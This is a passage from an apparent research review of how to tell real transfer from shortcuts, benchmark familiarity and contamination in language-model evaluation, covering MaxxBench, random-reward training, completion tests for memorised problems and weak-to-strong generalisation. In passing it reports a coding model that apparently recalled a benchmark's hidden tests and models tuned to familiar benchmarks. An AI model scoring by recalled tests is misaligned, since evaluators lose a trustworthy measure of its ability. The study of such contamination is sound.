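| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (held-out questions) | 0.70 | 85% | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% | 16.21% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 55% | 3.22% |

(The paper also prints slightly higher values for the first two, 0.87 and 0.78.)

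Two of the five datasets, SearchQA and Natural Questions, were much worse at revealing shortcuts than a plain test on held-out source questions. They also have the most unusual formats. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections, and Natural Questions passages contain references. The team suspects that these datasets mostly test whether a model can cope with the format. Even a high τ doesn't guarantee a reliable order at the top of the ranking, where people choose a model. Picking the top model on NewsQA or Natural Questions could mean picking one that relies 23% more on shortcuts.

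The last column is evidence that datasets share shortcuts. A model trained only on TriviaQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. Even the models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA relied significantly on three and four of the seven inspected shortcuts, respectively. When a model trained on one of these datasets scores well on another, it may have carried over a shortcut along with the skill, or instead of it.

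But we can't tell from the column which dataset makes a good test. Training on TriviaQA produced one of the most shortcut-prone models, yet TriviaQA was still the best dataset for ranking other models. Štefánik and colleagues looked at dataset size and passage length, among other things, and found no robust explanation for why some datasets produce worse models.

The comparison also favours SQuAD somewhat, because the team measured reliance on the same held-out questions used to compute SQuAD's own accuracy. With few models, a few swaps in the ranking can also change τ a lot. Such swaps probably don't explain the gap between 0.8 and 0.1, but the order of the top four could easily change with other models.

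### Small changes to familiar tasks

For current coding agents, the suspected shortcut is often familiarity with the benchmark. Developers may have tuned a model to do well on certain well-known tasks, and it then applies habits that suit those tasks. Evaluators can change the tasks slightly so that the shortcut no longer works.

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, modifies DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the DeepSWE tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the projects, to limit contamination. The grading programs were also written by hand, so that they check what the software does and not how the agent wrote it. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by requiring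 lowercase file names, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with two recent Chinese models. The scores are the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Model | Original 89 tasks | Changed 89 tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 pp |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 pp |

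The models made four attempts at each original task and two at each changed one. If the attempts are independent, each drop has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops.

The changed tasks may simply be harder, since an extra requirement is one more thing to get wrong, and a model with no exposure to DeepSWE would presumably score somewhat lower on them too. But for added difficulty to explain the whole drop, the changes would have to spoil 18% of the attempts in which DeepSeek's model would otherwise have succeeded, and 19% of Kimi's. That seems like a lot for a rule about file names, though less so for altered starting code. Qin and colleagues read the drops as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark, which is plausible, and in Kimi's case they also found signs that the model could recall hidden tests.

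The replication lacks a model that cannot have been tuned on DeepSWE, such as one released before the benchmark. If such a model lost 3 points on the changed tasks, familiarity would explain most of the other two drops. A loss of 13 points would mean that the changed tasks are harder, which would account for nearly all of those drops. A breakdown of the losses across the 89 tasks would also help. If a few tasks went from always solved to never solved, that would suggest a problem with particular edits.

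Both models still solved most of the changed tasks, so most of their performance did not depend on the exact wording, whatever they had learned from or about DeepSWE.

### Moving away from the training item in steps

MaxxBench has one changed version of each task, while *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of versions that differ increasingly from the items a model trained on. It takes 64 programming competition problems as training items, called seeds, and has four test problems for each, 256 in all. A model might take the shortcut of recognising the seed and reproducing its solution, and each step in the series removes another cue it could use to do so.

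- **D0** is the seed itself, to be solved in Python, so it measures recall.
- **D1** is the same problem, but the model must solve it in C++.
- **D2** tells a new story around the same computation. The form of the input and output, the tests and the algorithm all stay the same.
- **D3** is a different problem from the same category of algorithms.
- **D4** is a recent problem chosen without regard to the seed.

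Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, was trained on the seeds in two ways. In supervised tuning, the model imitates a reference solution and the reasoning behind it. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the model's program passes the tests.

More training usually raises both recall and transfer, so a method can look better at transfer merely because it trained longer. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved versions of each model during training and compared the methods at equal recall. The table gives pass rates when both methods solved about 60% of the seeds.

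| Test level | Untrained | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0, the seed | 26% | 61% | 60% |
| D1, other language | 24% | 41% | 54% |
| D2, new story | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| D3, same category | 24% | 19% | 33% |
| D4, unrelated | 22% | 22% | 35% |

Supervised tuning added 35 points on the seeds and almost nothing once the story had changed. The failed programs suggest why. On D1, 17.6% of the supervised model's programs failed to compile, against 5.5% after reinforcement learning, which suggests that imitating Python had damaged its C++. On the seeds, both methods greatly reduced the number of programs that used the wrong kind of algorithm. But on D2, the supervised model used the wrong kind about as often as before training, so it seems to have chosen its algorithm by recognising the text of the problem.

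The drop from D2 to D3 was even larger when the untrained model was given the solved seed together with the test problem. It passed 63% of the D2 problems but only 17% of the D3 problems, fewer than it passed without the example. The model could adapt the seed's solution to a new story, but it had no solution to adapt when the test problem shared only the seed's category.

How supervised tuning compares with reinforcement learning depends partly on who wrote the solutions used for tuning. When the team tuned the model on its own correct solutions instead of the reference ones, only 6.8% of its C++ programs failed to compile, and it kept more of its performance from D2 to D4. The ranking also depends on the stage of training. At 40% recall, the supervised model was ahead on D1, with 41% against 34%. It would therefore be premature to conclude that supervised tuning memorises and reinforcement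 learning generalises.

The results for the largest shifts are the least reliable. All methods scored about the same on D3 and D4 with 256 seeds instead of 64, and also with a model from another family. Reinforcement learning kept its advantage on D1 in both checks. In the table, reinforcement learning gained more on unrelated problems (13 points) than on problems from the seed's own category (9). The gain on unrelated problems can hardly come from the algorithms in the seeds. It may come from a general habit, such as finishing the program in time, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

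### Harder items and unusual items

People whose model fails a targeted test often reply that the new items are just harder. This is sometimes true, and several controls can determine whether it is.

The easiest check is to score the untrained model on the same items. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the untrained model passes between 22% and 29% of the problems at every level, so the far problems were not much harder for this model, even though the average difficulty rating rises from 1,706 at D0 to 2,076 at D4. The gains are also already measured relative to the untrained model's score at each level.

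Another control is the target-trained ceiling, which is the accuracy the same model reaches when trained on target data. If this accuracy is high, the model is capable of handling the items, and its earlier failure came from what it learned from the source data. Clymer and colleagues tuned their models on at most 650 target examples, and accuracy came close to 100% on most of their targets. The ceiling had almost no relation to how well the source-trained models did.

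The ceiling can mislead if the target has shortcuts of its own. In one group of their datasets, which tests whether a model panders to the user's opinion, certain prompts gave away the correct answer perfectly. They trained on cleaned versions of such datasets to avoid an inflated ceiling. (They also divide target scores by the ceiling, a ratio they call elicitation.)

A changed item may also be wrong or unclear, in which case even a perfect model would fail it. Clymer and colleagues had a student judge samples from seven of their datasets, and the student agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average. The exception was a dataset about which of two comments in an online debate had won more votes, where agreement was 61%. This kind of check can remove many programming tasks. *RealSWE* (2026) recounts that 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench for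 vague descriptions and tests that check the wrong things, and only 500 tasks remained.

*RealSWE*, which measures how coding agents cope with more realistic user requests, also ran into the opposite problem, because some original tasks were too hard. The plan was to use DeepSWE, but only 19 of its tasks met the paper's criteria, and the best of the paper's four models solved none of them in the original wording. A model that scores 0% on the original tasks can't score lower on the changed versions, so it would have looked perfectly robust.

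Zhou and colleagues avoided both extremes when they built their business tasks. They accepted a group of tasks only if a trial agent scored roughly 40 to 60% on the test tasks without practice and below 80% with it. A fully informed agent scores 91.6% on the whole benchmark, so even a score near 80% leaves some room for improvement. They also scattered each company's rules over the practice tasks and recombined them in the test tasks, so an agent could not succeed by repeating the answer to a practice task.

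Critics are right that targeted items are unusual. Researchers choose them because a shortcut fails on them, and Clymer and colleagues selected the 15 shifts in their final benchmark partly because ordinary tuning did badly on them. A score on such a set therefore does not estimate accuracy in everyday use. In the invented example, the model that gets 34% when a wrong option is always longest still gets about 70% on new questions that resemble the original ones.

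How much a shortcut matters in practice depends on how often it fails in the data the model will be used on, and whether that rate might change. A team can estimate the rate by counting the items in a natural sample where the shortcut fails. It should then report the natural and targeted scores separately, because an average of the two depends on how many items of each kind the team happened to include.

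### Conclusions from a failure and from a pass

If the score is lower on the changed items than on the originals, and the controls rule out harder or faulty items, the team can conclude that some of the original score depended on whatever the edit removed. The evidence for the named shortcut is good if a similar edit that leaves it in place does not lower the score. For a claim of transfer, the team should compare the drop before and after source training. If the two drops are equally large, the model already relied on the shortcut before source training, and the transfer effect may still be real.

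A model that fails such a test may still have learned something. Zhang and colleagues' supervised model gained 17 points in C++, and the invented model kept 6 of its 15 points when length was no longer a clue.

Passing a targeted test supports only the conclusion that the model doesn't depend on that shortcut in the form tested. Other shortcuts may remain, and researchers can't write targeted tests for ones they haven't thought of. Few have been documented so far. Štefánik and colleagues found seven for question answering, three for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and one for learning from examples in the prompt. A pass is evidence of transfer only if the untrained model does worse on the same items.

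Passing a test is weaker evidence of transfer as the test gets older. DeepSWE's tasks were newly written to limit contamination, but it soon became the familiar benchmark that MaxxBench had to alter. The obvious remedy is to keep making new versions, and automation has made this much faster. Zhou and colleagues' pipeline doubled their benchmark from 120 to 240 tasks in two days.

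## Separating source training from shared pretraining

A model that learned the task in pretraining can pass a targeted test and solve fresh target items without any shortcut. Source training may then appear to have caused an ability the model already had.

Often the base model can already do both the mathematics and the programming tasks but answers erratically. It may continue the question instead of answering it, or keep writing until it hits the length limit. Training on a few thousand mathematics problems with a reward for correct boxed answers can fix much of this, and the programming score may then rise too, even if no mathematical skill transferred.

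Researchers have four controls for this, and the cheapest is to test the untrained model properly.

### The untrained model under its best prompt

The no-source baseline depends heavily on the prompt. Chat models expect a template, a fixed set of markers around the user's text and the reply, but a base model may never have learned to use one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the MATH-500 competition problems, with and without the official template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, got 72.2% right when it saw only the problem and 50.6% with the template. The general base model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67.6% to 40.0%. The chat version of the mathematics model hardly changed (83.6% and 82.2%), so unfamiliarity with the template is the likely cause.

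Something similar may explain why one team measured Qwen3-4B-Base's starting score on MATH-500 at about 40% and another measured it at 72%. Wu and colleagues got 68.0% from the same model without a template.

If a team tests Qwen2.5-Math-7B only with the template, training can add more than 20 points just by adapting the model to that template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning against the official scores of the starting models and other standardised evaluations. In most of the papers the reported baseline was far too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. They list simple fixes, such as using the recommended sampling settings, the same length limit, a better program for reading the answers, and a few worked examples in the prompt. The comparison is a little uneven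 because some of the official scores used worked examples and the papers' scores did not. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training.

The best prompt isn't always a sensible one. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to the task improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. A team should therefore try the same set of prompts on the untrained and trained models, and choose the best prompt for each using items that are not in the test. If the trained model still scores higher when each model uses its best prompt, the team can rule out that source training only taught the model to cope with the test's format.

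### Training on labels that carry no information

Source training also changes a model in ways that have nothing to do with the labels being right. The model may write longer answers, or settle on one way of solving problems. The shuffled-label control repeats the source training with the same items and the same number of steps, but with labels or rewards that say nothing about correctness. The difference between the two trained models is the part of the gain that depends on correct labels:

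contribution of correct labels = A(trained on true labels) − A(trained on shuffled labels)

The idea comes from John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 work on probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a model's internal activations. A probe trained on labelled words may learn the property from the labels, even if the model doesn't represent it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recalls their question as whether the representation contains the structure or the probe has "just learned the task". To find out, Hewitt and Liang added a control task in which each word gets a random label. A probe that also does well on the control task is good at memorising, so its success on the real task is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

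In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a random label is a random reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 300 steps and rewarded each response with probability one half, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Changing the probability to 0.001, 0.3 or 0.7 mainly affected how quickly accuracy rose. With a probability of zero, the model didn't change, because every response received the same reward.

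The next table puts these results beside the untrained scores from Wu and colleagues.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, as tested by Shao and colleagues | 49.4% |
| Untrained, with template, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 50.6% |
| Untrained, without template, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 72.2% |
| Trained with a reward for any boxed answer | 63.2% |
| Trained with random rewards | 70.8% |
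| Trained with rewards for correct answers | 78.5% |

Training with correct rewards scored only 7.7 points higher than training with random ones, and 6.3 points higher than the untrained model without a template. A team that saw only the first and last rows would attribute a 29-point gain to the reward. However, the scores come from two teams, and the trained models might also have done better with another prompt.

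Shao and colleagues got an even larger gain, 24.1 points, by rewarding wrong answers. This differs from a shuffled-label control because the wrong labels were answers that the model itself had given most often, so the reward still carried information about which responses to prefer.

A model trained with random rewards still works on the source problems and may learn something from them. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment by Donovan Clay and colleagues in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematics problems, but hardly improved its MATH score when the prompts were everyday requests from WildChat. A gain in the shuffled-label control therefore can't be due to correct labels, but could still be due to the source problems.

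### A second model family

Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight other models, including Meta's Llama 3 models and OLMo-2 from the Allen Institute for AI. Random rewards improved the Llama and OLMo models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers. Wu and colleagues found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama chat model.

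Testing a second model family, pretrained on different data, helps show whether the procedure works on models in general. If only one family improves, the procedure probably depends on something in that family's pretraining. The control can't identify what, because families also differ in architecture and initial ability. If both families improve, shared pretraining could still be the reason, since all of them learn from much the same web data. Shao and colleagues tested two recently published methods that need very little supervision, and both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the other models.

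Qwen2.5-Math's improvement after training with random rewards may come from a habit it picked up in pretraining. It often reasons by writing Python code, though it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the rewards tested, including random ones, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% or more.

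Writing code more often doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, writing code in every answer would raise the total only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points out of the 21.4. The model must also have improved within at least one of the groups. Writing code may account for even less than 11.5 points, because the problems on which the model writes code could be easier.

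### Equal practice for every model

Prompts can't fully make up for a difference in practice. Some developers include questions and answers in their pretraining data, or choose the data by how well small trial models trained on it do on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require test items, and they don't consider it cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave athletes an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and everyone came to use it.

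Their remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such pretraining practices. They then fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

Here C is the computation spent on pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat chance, r is chance accuracy, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore how much more accurate newer models are than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation.

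Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other datasets before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The lead shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks. Older models gained far more from the tuning, and some rose from chance level by more than ten points.

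Memorised test questions could also produce such a lead, so the team changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Evaluators usually score these by comparing the probability a model gives each answer as a continuation of the question. In this format the newer models had no significant lead. When the team listed the same answers as lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions hadn't changed, so memorising them can't explain the lead. The newer models' lead on MMLU also nearly vanished without lettered options. Apparently, the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't know much more.

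The mathematics result is harder to interpret. Models tuned on 600,000 worked problems learn both mathematics and the format of the test. The equal scores on GSM8K therefore mean that a modest amount of tuning can supply whatever advantage the newer models had, not that the advantage was superficial.

The same adjustment would work for a claim of transfer. The team would take the model before and after source training, tune both versions on the same data in the target's format, and compare them again. If the source-trained version still leads, familiarity with the format doesn't explain its lead. If the lead disappears, the result is ambiguous, because heavy tuning can also erase a real difference between the two. This is a reason to tune no more than the format requires and to publish the scores from before tuning as well.

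### Why random rewards work

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about which answers are right, so much of Qwen's 21-point gain must have come from something already in the model. Researchers disagree about whether this was memorised answers to the test problems or a general ability that the model wasn't using.

It's odd that random rewards change a model in any consistent direction. Shao and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each problem and compares their rewards. With rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, it makes the first and third responses more likely and the other two less likely. When rewards are random, these changes should cancel out over time.

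The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the drift to clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and on average a random reward pushes it back if it leaves this band on either side. For a token with probability 0.85, the band runs from 0.68 to 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token can leave the band only at the bottom, and the average push is upwards. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. As Mao and colleagues summarise it, clipping bias alone doesn't explain the gains, and stronger models benefit because they give fewer wrong responses that random rewards could reinforce.

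#### Evidence for memorised answers

Wu and colleagues looked for memorised problems by showing a model the first 60% of each problem and checking whether it wrote the rest word for word. (There are other ways to detect exposure, but this one needs no access to the training data.)

| Benchmark | Problems | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed by Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
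| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The two AIME rows come from the same American competition a year apart, and the later problems came out after Qwen2.5. It's hard to explain the 54.6% or the fall from 20% to zero unless the model had seen the older problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when it was shown only the first 60% of each problem.

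The Llama base model, which Wu and colleagues emphasise, is a poor comparison for that second figure because it could answer few of the problems even when they were complete. It answered 2.4% of the shortened problems and 1.6% of the complete ones. Llama's chat version is a better comparison, and it answered 15.0% of the shortened problems and 43.6% of the complete ones. Evidently some answers can be guessed from part of a problem, but far fewer than half.

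To see whether random rewards also work on problems that no model can have memorised, the team generated new arithmetic. A program combined whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and kept 300 for testing. Because the answers have many decimals, the correct reward gave partial credit. For a model answer a and a true answer b, it was

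r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

with ε a tiny constant. An answer of 100.1 instead of 100 earns about 0.95.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, which faded on ten-step ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason for Qwen's gains on MATH-500.

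The completion test is strong evidence that the problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that this exposure caused the gains, because it changes the type of problem as well as whether the model had seen it. Long sums with decimals leave little room for a better approach, so the model may lack the kind of unused ability on them that random rewards bring out on other tasks. Freshly written competition problems would be a closer match, and AIME 2025 comes nearest to that. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewards other than correct ones changed the AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, compared with about 10 points on AIME 2024.

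The finding also affects transfer studies that did not use random rewards. Wu and colleagues gave the completion test to Qwen3-4B-Base, the model whose MATH-500 score rose by 24 points after training on logic puzzles. It completed 21.8% of the problems. Some of the apparent transfer from puzzles to mathematics could therefore be better recall of MATH-500.

#### A mechanism inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training with incorrect rewards, the model's perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose, meaning it got better at predicting these answers but worse at predicting language in general. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

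The team then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the correct answers. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of an answer and that later layers adapt to the result. When they reset the feed-forward parts of layers 18 to 20 to their untrained weights, accuracy on the suspected leaked problems in MATH-500 fell from 98% to 86%. Accuracy on problems the model had solved all along hardly changed.

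The findings depend heavily on how the study picked the suspected problems. It treats a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes that every problem the model newly solved was leaked. It also treats MinervaMath as contaminated because the score on it shifted so much, although the completion test found almost no memorised problem text in it. Before training, the model scored 78% on the leaked set from MATH-500. If these are the same problems it had supposedly got wrong, many of the original failures must have come from formatting or from chance in sampling.

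Their most cautious experiment avoids some of this. They trained a detector to flag problems where the model seems to recall an answer, and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only on flagged problems. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly solved, and the model no longer solved 19 of them. The detector flagged no problems in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

So about 15% of the newly solved problems demonstrably required retrieval from memory. The true share may well be higher, since the intervention only halved the activity of a few neurons. The unchanged scores on the new benchmarks prove little, because the team intervened only when the detector flagged a problem. In a more informative test, the team strengthened or weakened selected neurons in layer 18 on every problem. This changed accuracy by about 4 points on the contaminated data and had no consistent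 effect on clean data.

Even Yan and colleagues don't attribute every gain to memory. On LiveMathBench, where they found no leakage, the model improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They suggest that it had learned to lay out its solutions better or was using an ability it already had.

#### Gains on newly generated problems

Mao and colleagues tested that possibility with OLMo-2, whose developers publish checkpoints (copies of the model saved during pretraining). Its pretraining has a long first stage on mostly web text and a short second stage, called mid-training, on selected and more task-focused data. Mao's team generated GSM8K-style word problems and trained checkpoints on them for 500 steps, with either correct or random rewards.

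| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first stage | 2.5% | 79.5 pp | 4.3 pp |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | not given here | 26.8 pp |

At a very early checkpoint, neither reward helped by more than about half a point. The 26.8-point random-reward gain in the second row comes from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The mean change also varied across twelve mid-training checkpoints, from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw nothing similar in the finished OLMo-2, though they also used a different test.

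Mao and colleagues also tested whether later checkpoints improve only because they write better responses, with fewer mistakes that could be rewarded at random. They saved responses from both checkpoints in the table, assigned random rewards once, and trained each checkpoint on each set separately, with 16 runs per combination.

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best run |
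|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of first stage | End of first stage | 2.5% | 0.6 pp | 9.5% |
| End of first stage | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 pp | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of first stage | 2.5% | 2.9 pp | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 pp | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical responses and rewards, so the quality of the responses isn't the only factor. But most of the second row's mean gain of 4.5 points comes from one of its sixteen runs. That run gained 66.5 points, which adds 4.2 points to the mean, while the other fifteen gained less than half a point on average. The last row is better evidence, because no single run could produce a mean that large.

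The random-token experiment replaced the mathematics problems with randomly chosen tokens and again used random rewards. Training started from a checkpoint taken 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which scored 20.5% on real problems. In one condition, the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the whole prompt was random. The best of 32 runs with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while no recorded score in any run without it went above 23%.

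The model can't have learned mathematics from these prompts, since they contained none. The instruction must have prompted it to behave as it would on a real problem, and by luck some runs strengthened useful parts of that behaviour. Mao and colleagues admit that the change may be as shallow as producing answers more reliably. The best run's score also needs careful interpretation. They prove that rewards drawn independently of the responses carry no information about correctness, but picking a run by its test score reintroduces that information. We can use the best run to show what is possible, but we need the mean to estimate the expected result.

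These results are good evidence that memorised test items can't explain every gain from random rewards. But new problems generated from a template still resemble old ones, and as Mao and colleagues say, generating them doesn't prove that a huge training corpus contained nothing equivalent. Memory could also still play a large role in Qwen's MATH-500 scores, since these results come from a different model and test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues against contamination in Qwen's case because its training datasets don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math. But Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the problems used for testing, not those used for training.

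Whether the gain comes from better use of existing ability or from memorised answers, it draws on pretraining, so a team can't credit it to the correct labels in its source data. The difference would show on fresh target items, where only better use of existing ability would still help.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The same difficulty arises when the source labels come from another model. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned large pretrained models on labels written by smaller, less accurate ones. The large models consistently became more accurate than the smaller ones, a result the team called weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers study it as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

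The large model may have learned how to do the tasks in pretraining, with the small model's weak labels only indicating which task to do. Its pretraining data include text by people who could do the tasks well, such as solved exercises and reviews with ratings attached. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this problem and called it pretraining leakage. It makes the experiment too easy as a model of the future problem, because nobody has written correct solutions to tasks that people can't do.

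The controls for source training also apply, with little change, when a weak model supervises a large one. If the large model already beats its supervisor with a good prompt and no tuning, the weak labels didn't cause that lead. Tuning the large model on shuffled labels as well would show how much the weak labels contribute beyond practice with the format. The usual measure, performance gap recovered, includes neither comparison.

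Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong student needs pretraining to outperform the weak supervisor whose labels it trains on. In their mathematical model, an input x is a point in d dimensions, and its true label f(v\*·x) depends only on its position along one direction, v\*. The weak supervisor labels inputs using a somewhat wrong direction. The student trains only on those labels, and has to find a direction w with lower error on the true labels than the supervisor's.

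A student without pretraining starts in a random direction. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, this direction is almost at right angles to the true one, with a correlation of about 1/√d. For d = 10,000, the correlation is about 0.01, which is an angle of about 89.4°. Yao and colleagues use an earlier result to show that such a student learns essentially nothing as d grows, even from correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d.

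Pretraining gives the student a better start. It sees inputs without labels, which vary more along one direction than along the others, and the student begins with that direction. If this places it close enough to v\*, the gradient g of the training loss on the weak labels satisfies

g · (w − v\*) ≥ μD² − φD

where D is the distance between w and v\*, μ measures the pull towards the truth, and φ bounds the bias from the supervisor's mistakes. The right-hand side equals D(μD − φ), which is positive as long as D is greater than φ/μ. Apart from noise, training then moves the student towards the truth until the supervisor's bias balances the pull. This gives an early improvement followed by a plateau. The proof guarantees the inequality only within 0.6° to 6.1° of v\*, depending on f, but in simulations the student succeeded from as far away as about 50°.

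Whether weak-to-strong generalisation requires pretraining depends partly on the assumptions. Yao and colleagues assume a function f with no linear or quadratic trend that a student could follow from a random start. They also note that other theoretical work gets weak-to-strong generalisation without pretraining, for example through strong regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions. Their own claim is about language models, and they support it with hundreds of checkpoints from OLMo and from Pythia, another family with published checkpoints. The strong model failed to beat its weak supervisor early in pretraining but succeeded later, and the change was fairly abrupt.

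This makes pretraining a likely precondition in practice, but it doesn't show that human solutions in the pretraining data are responsible. In the mathematical model, pretraining involves no labels at all, and the student still outperforms its supervisor. Comparing checkpoints can't separate the effect of general structure from that of human solutions, because additional web text contains more of both. To separate them, researchers would have to remove the human solutions to a task from the pretraining data and train again, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did when they removed drawings from CLIP's training images.

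## Finding target test items in the training data

A pretraining corpus that contains human solutions to a task may also contain the target's test items. A model could then score high on the target by recalling those items.

A team that claims transfer has to search both its own source data and the model's pretraining corpus for test items. The source data usually contain a few thousand items, so the team can search all of them. The pretraining corpus is much larger, and for most models only the developer has a copy. Everyone else has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it trained on a test item, which is much less reliable than searching the corpus.

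### Searching the corpus

The simplest search looks for copies of the test items. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran one on the full training data of OLMo 2, one of the few model families whose developers publish all of it. They wanted texts that the models had never seen, but a search for leaked test items has the same steps:

1. Build an index of the corpus that can report how often any phrase occurs in it.
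2. Split the test item into all its runs of 13 consecutive words. A 40-word question has 28 of them, starting at words 1 to 28.
3. Look up every run and calculate the share that occurs at least once.
4. Flag the item if this share reaches a threshold, which Shi and Xiang's team set at 20%.

A copy with one word changed, say the 20th, still contains 15 of the 28 runs, or 54%. But changing the 13th and 26th words leaves only 2 runs, or 7%, so the search misses the copy. The search also misses translations and most rewordings.

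The search can also flag items that aren't copies. The team looked for texts outside the training data, but found none below the threshold among scientific preprints or in a collection of mathematical proofs and code. Some of the flagged texts may have been in the training data in another version, while others probably just shared standard phrases with it. Someone should therefore read the matches and check whether they also contain the answer.

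An embedding search can find reworded test items. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The team retrieves the closest training items for each test item, and a person or a language model judges whether they pose the same problem, since the closest items often share only a topic. This is practical for a few thousand source items but takes far more computation for a whole pretraining corpus. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues argue in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) that methods for finding leaked items become less adequate as corpora grow to trillions of tokens. They add that test items can also reach a model indirectly, such as when it trains on another model's output.

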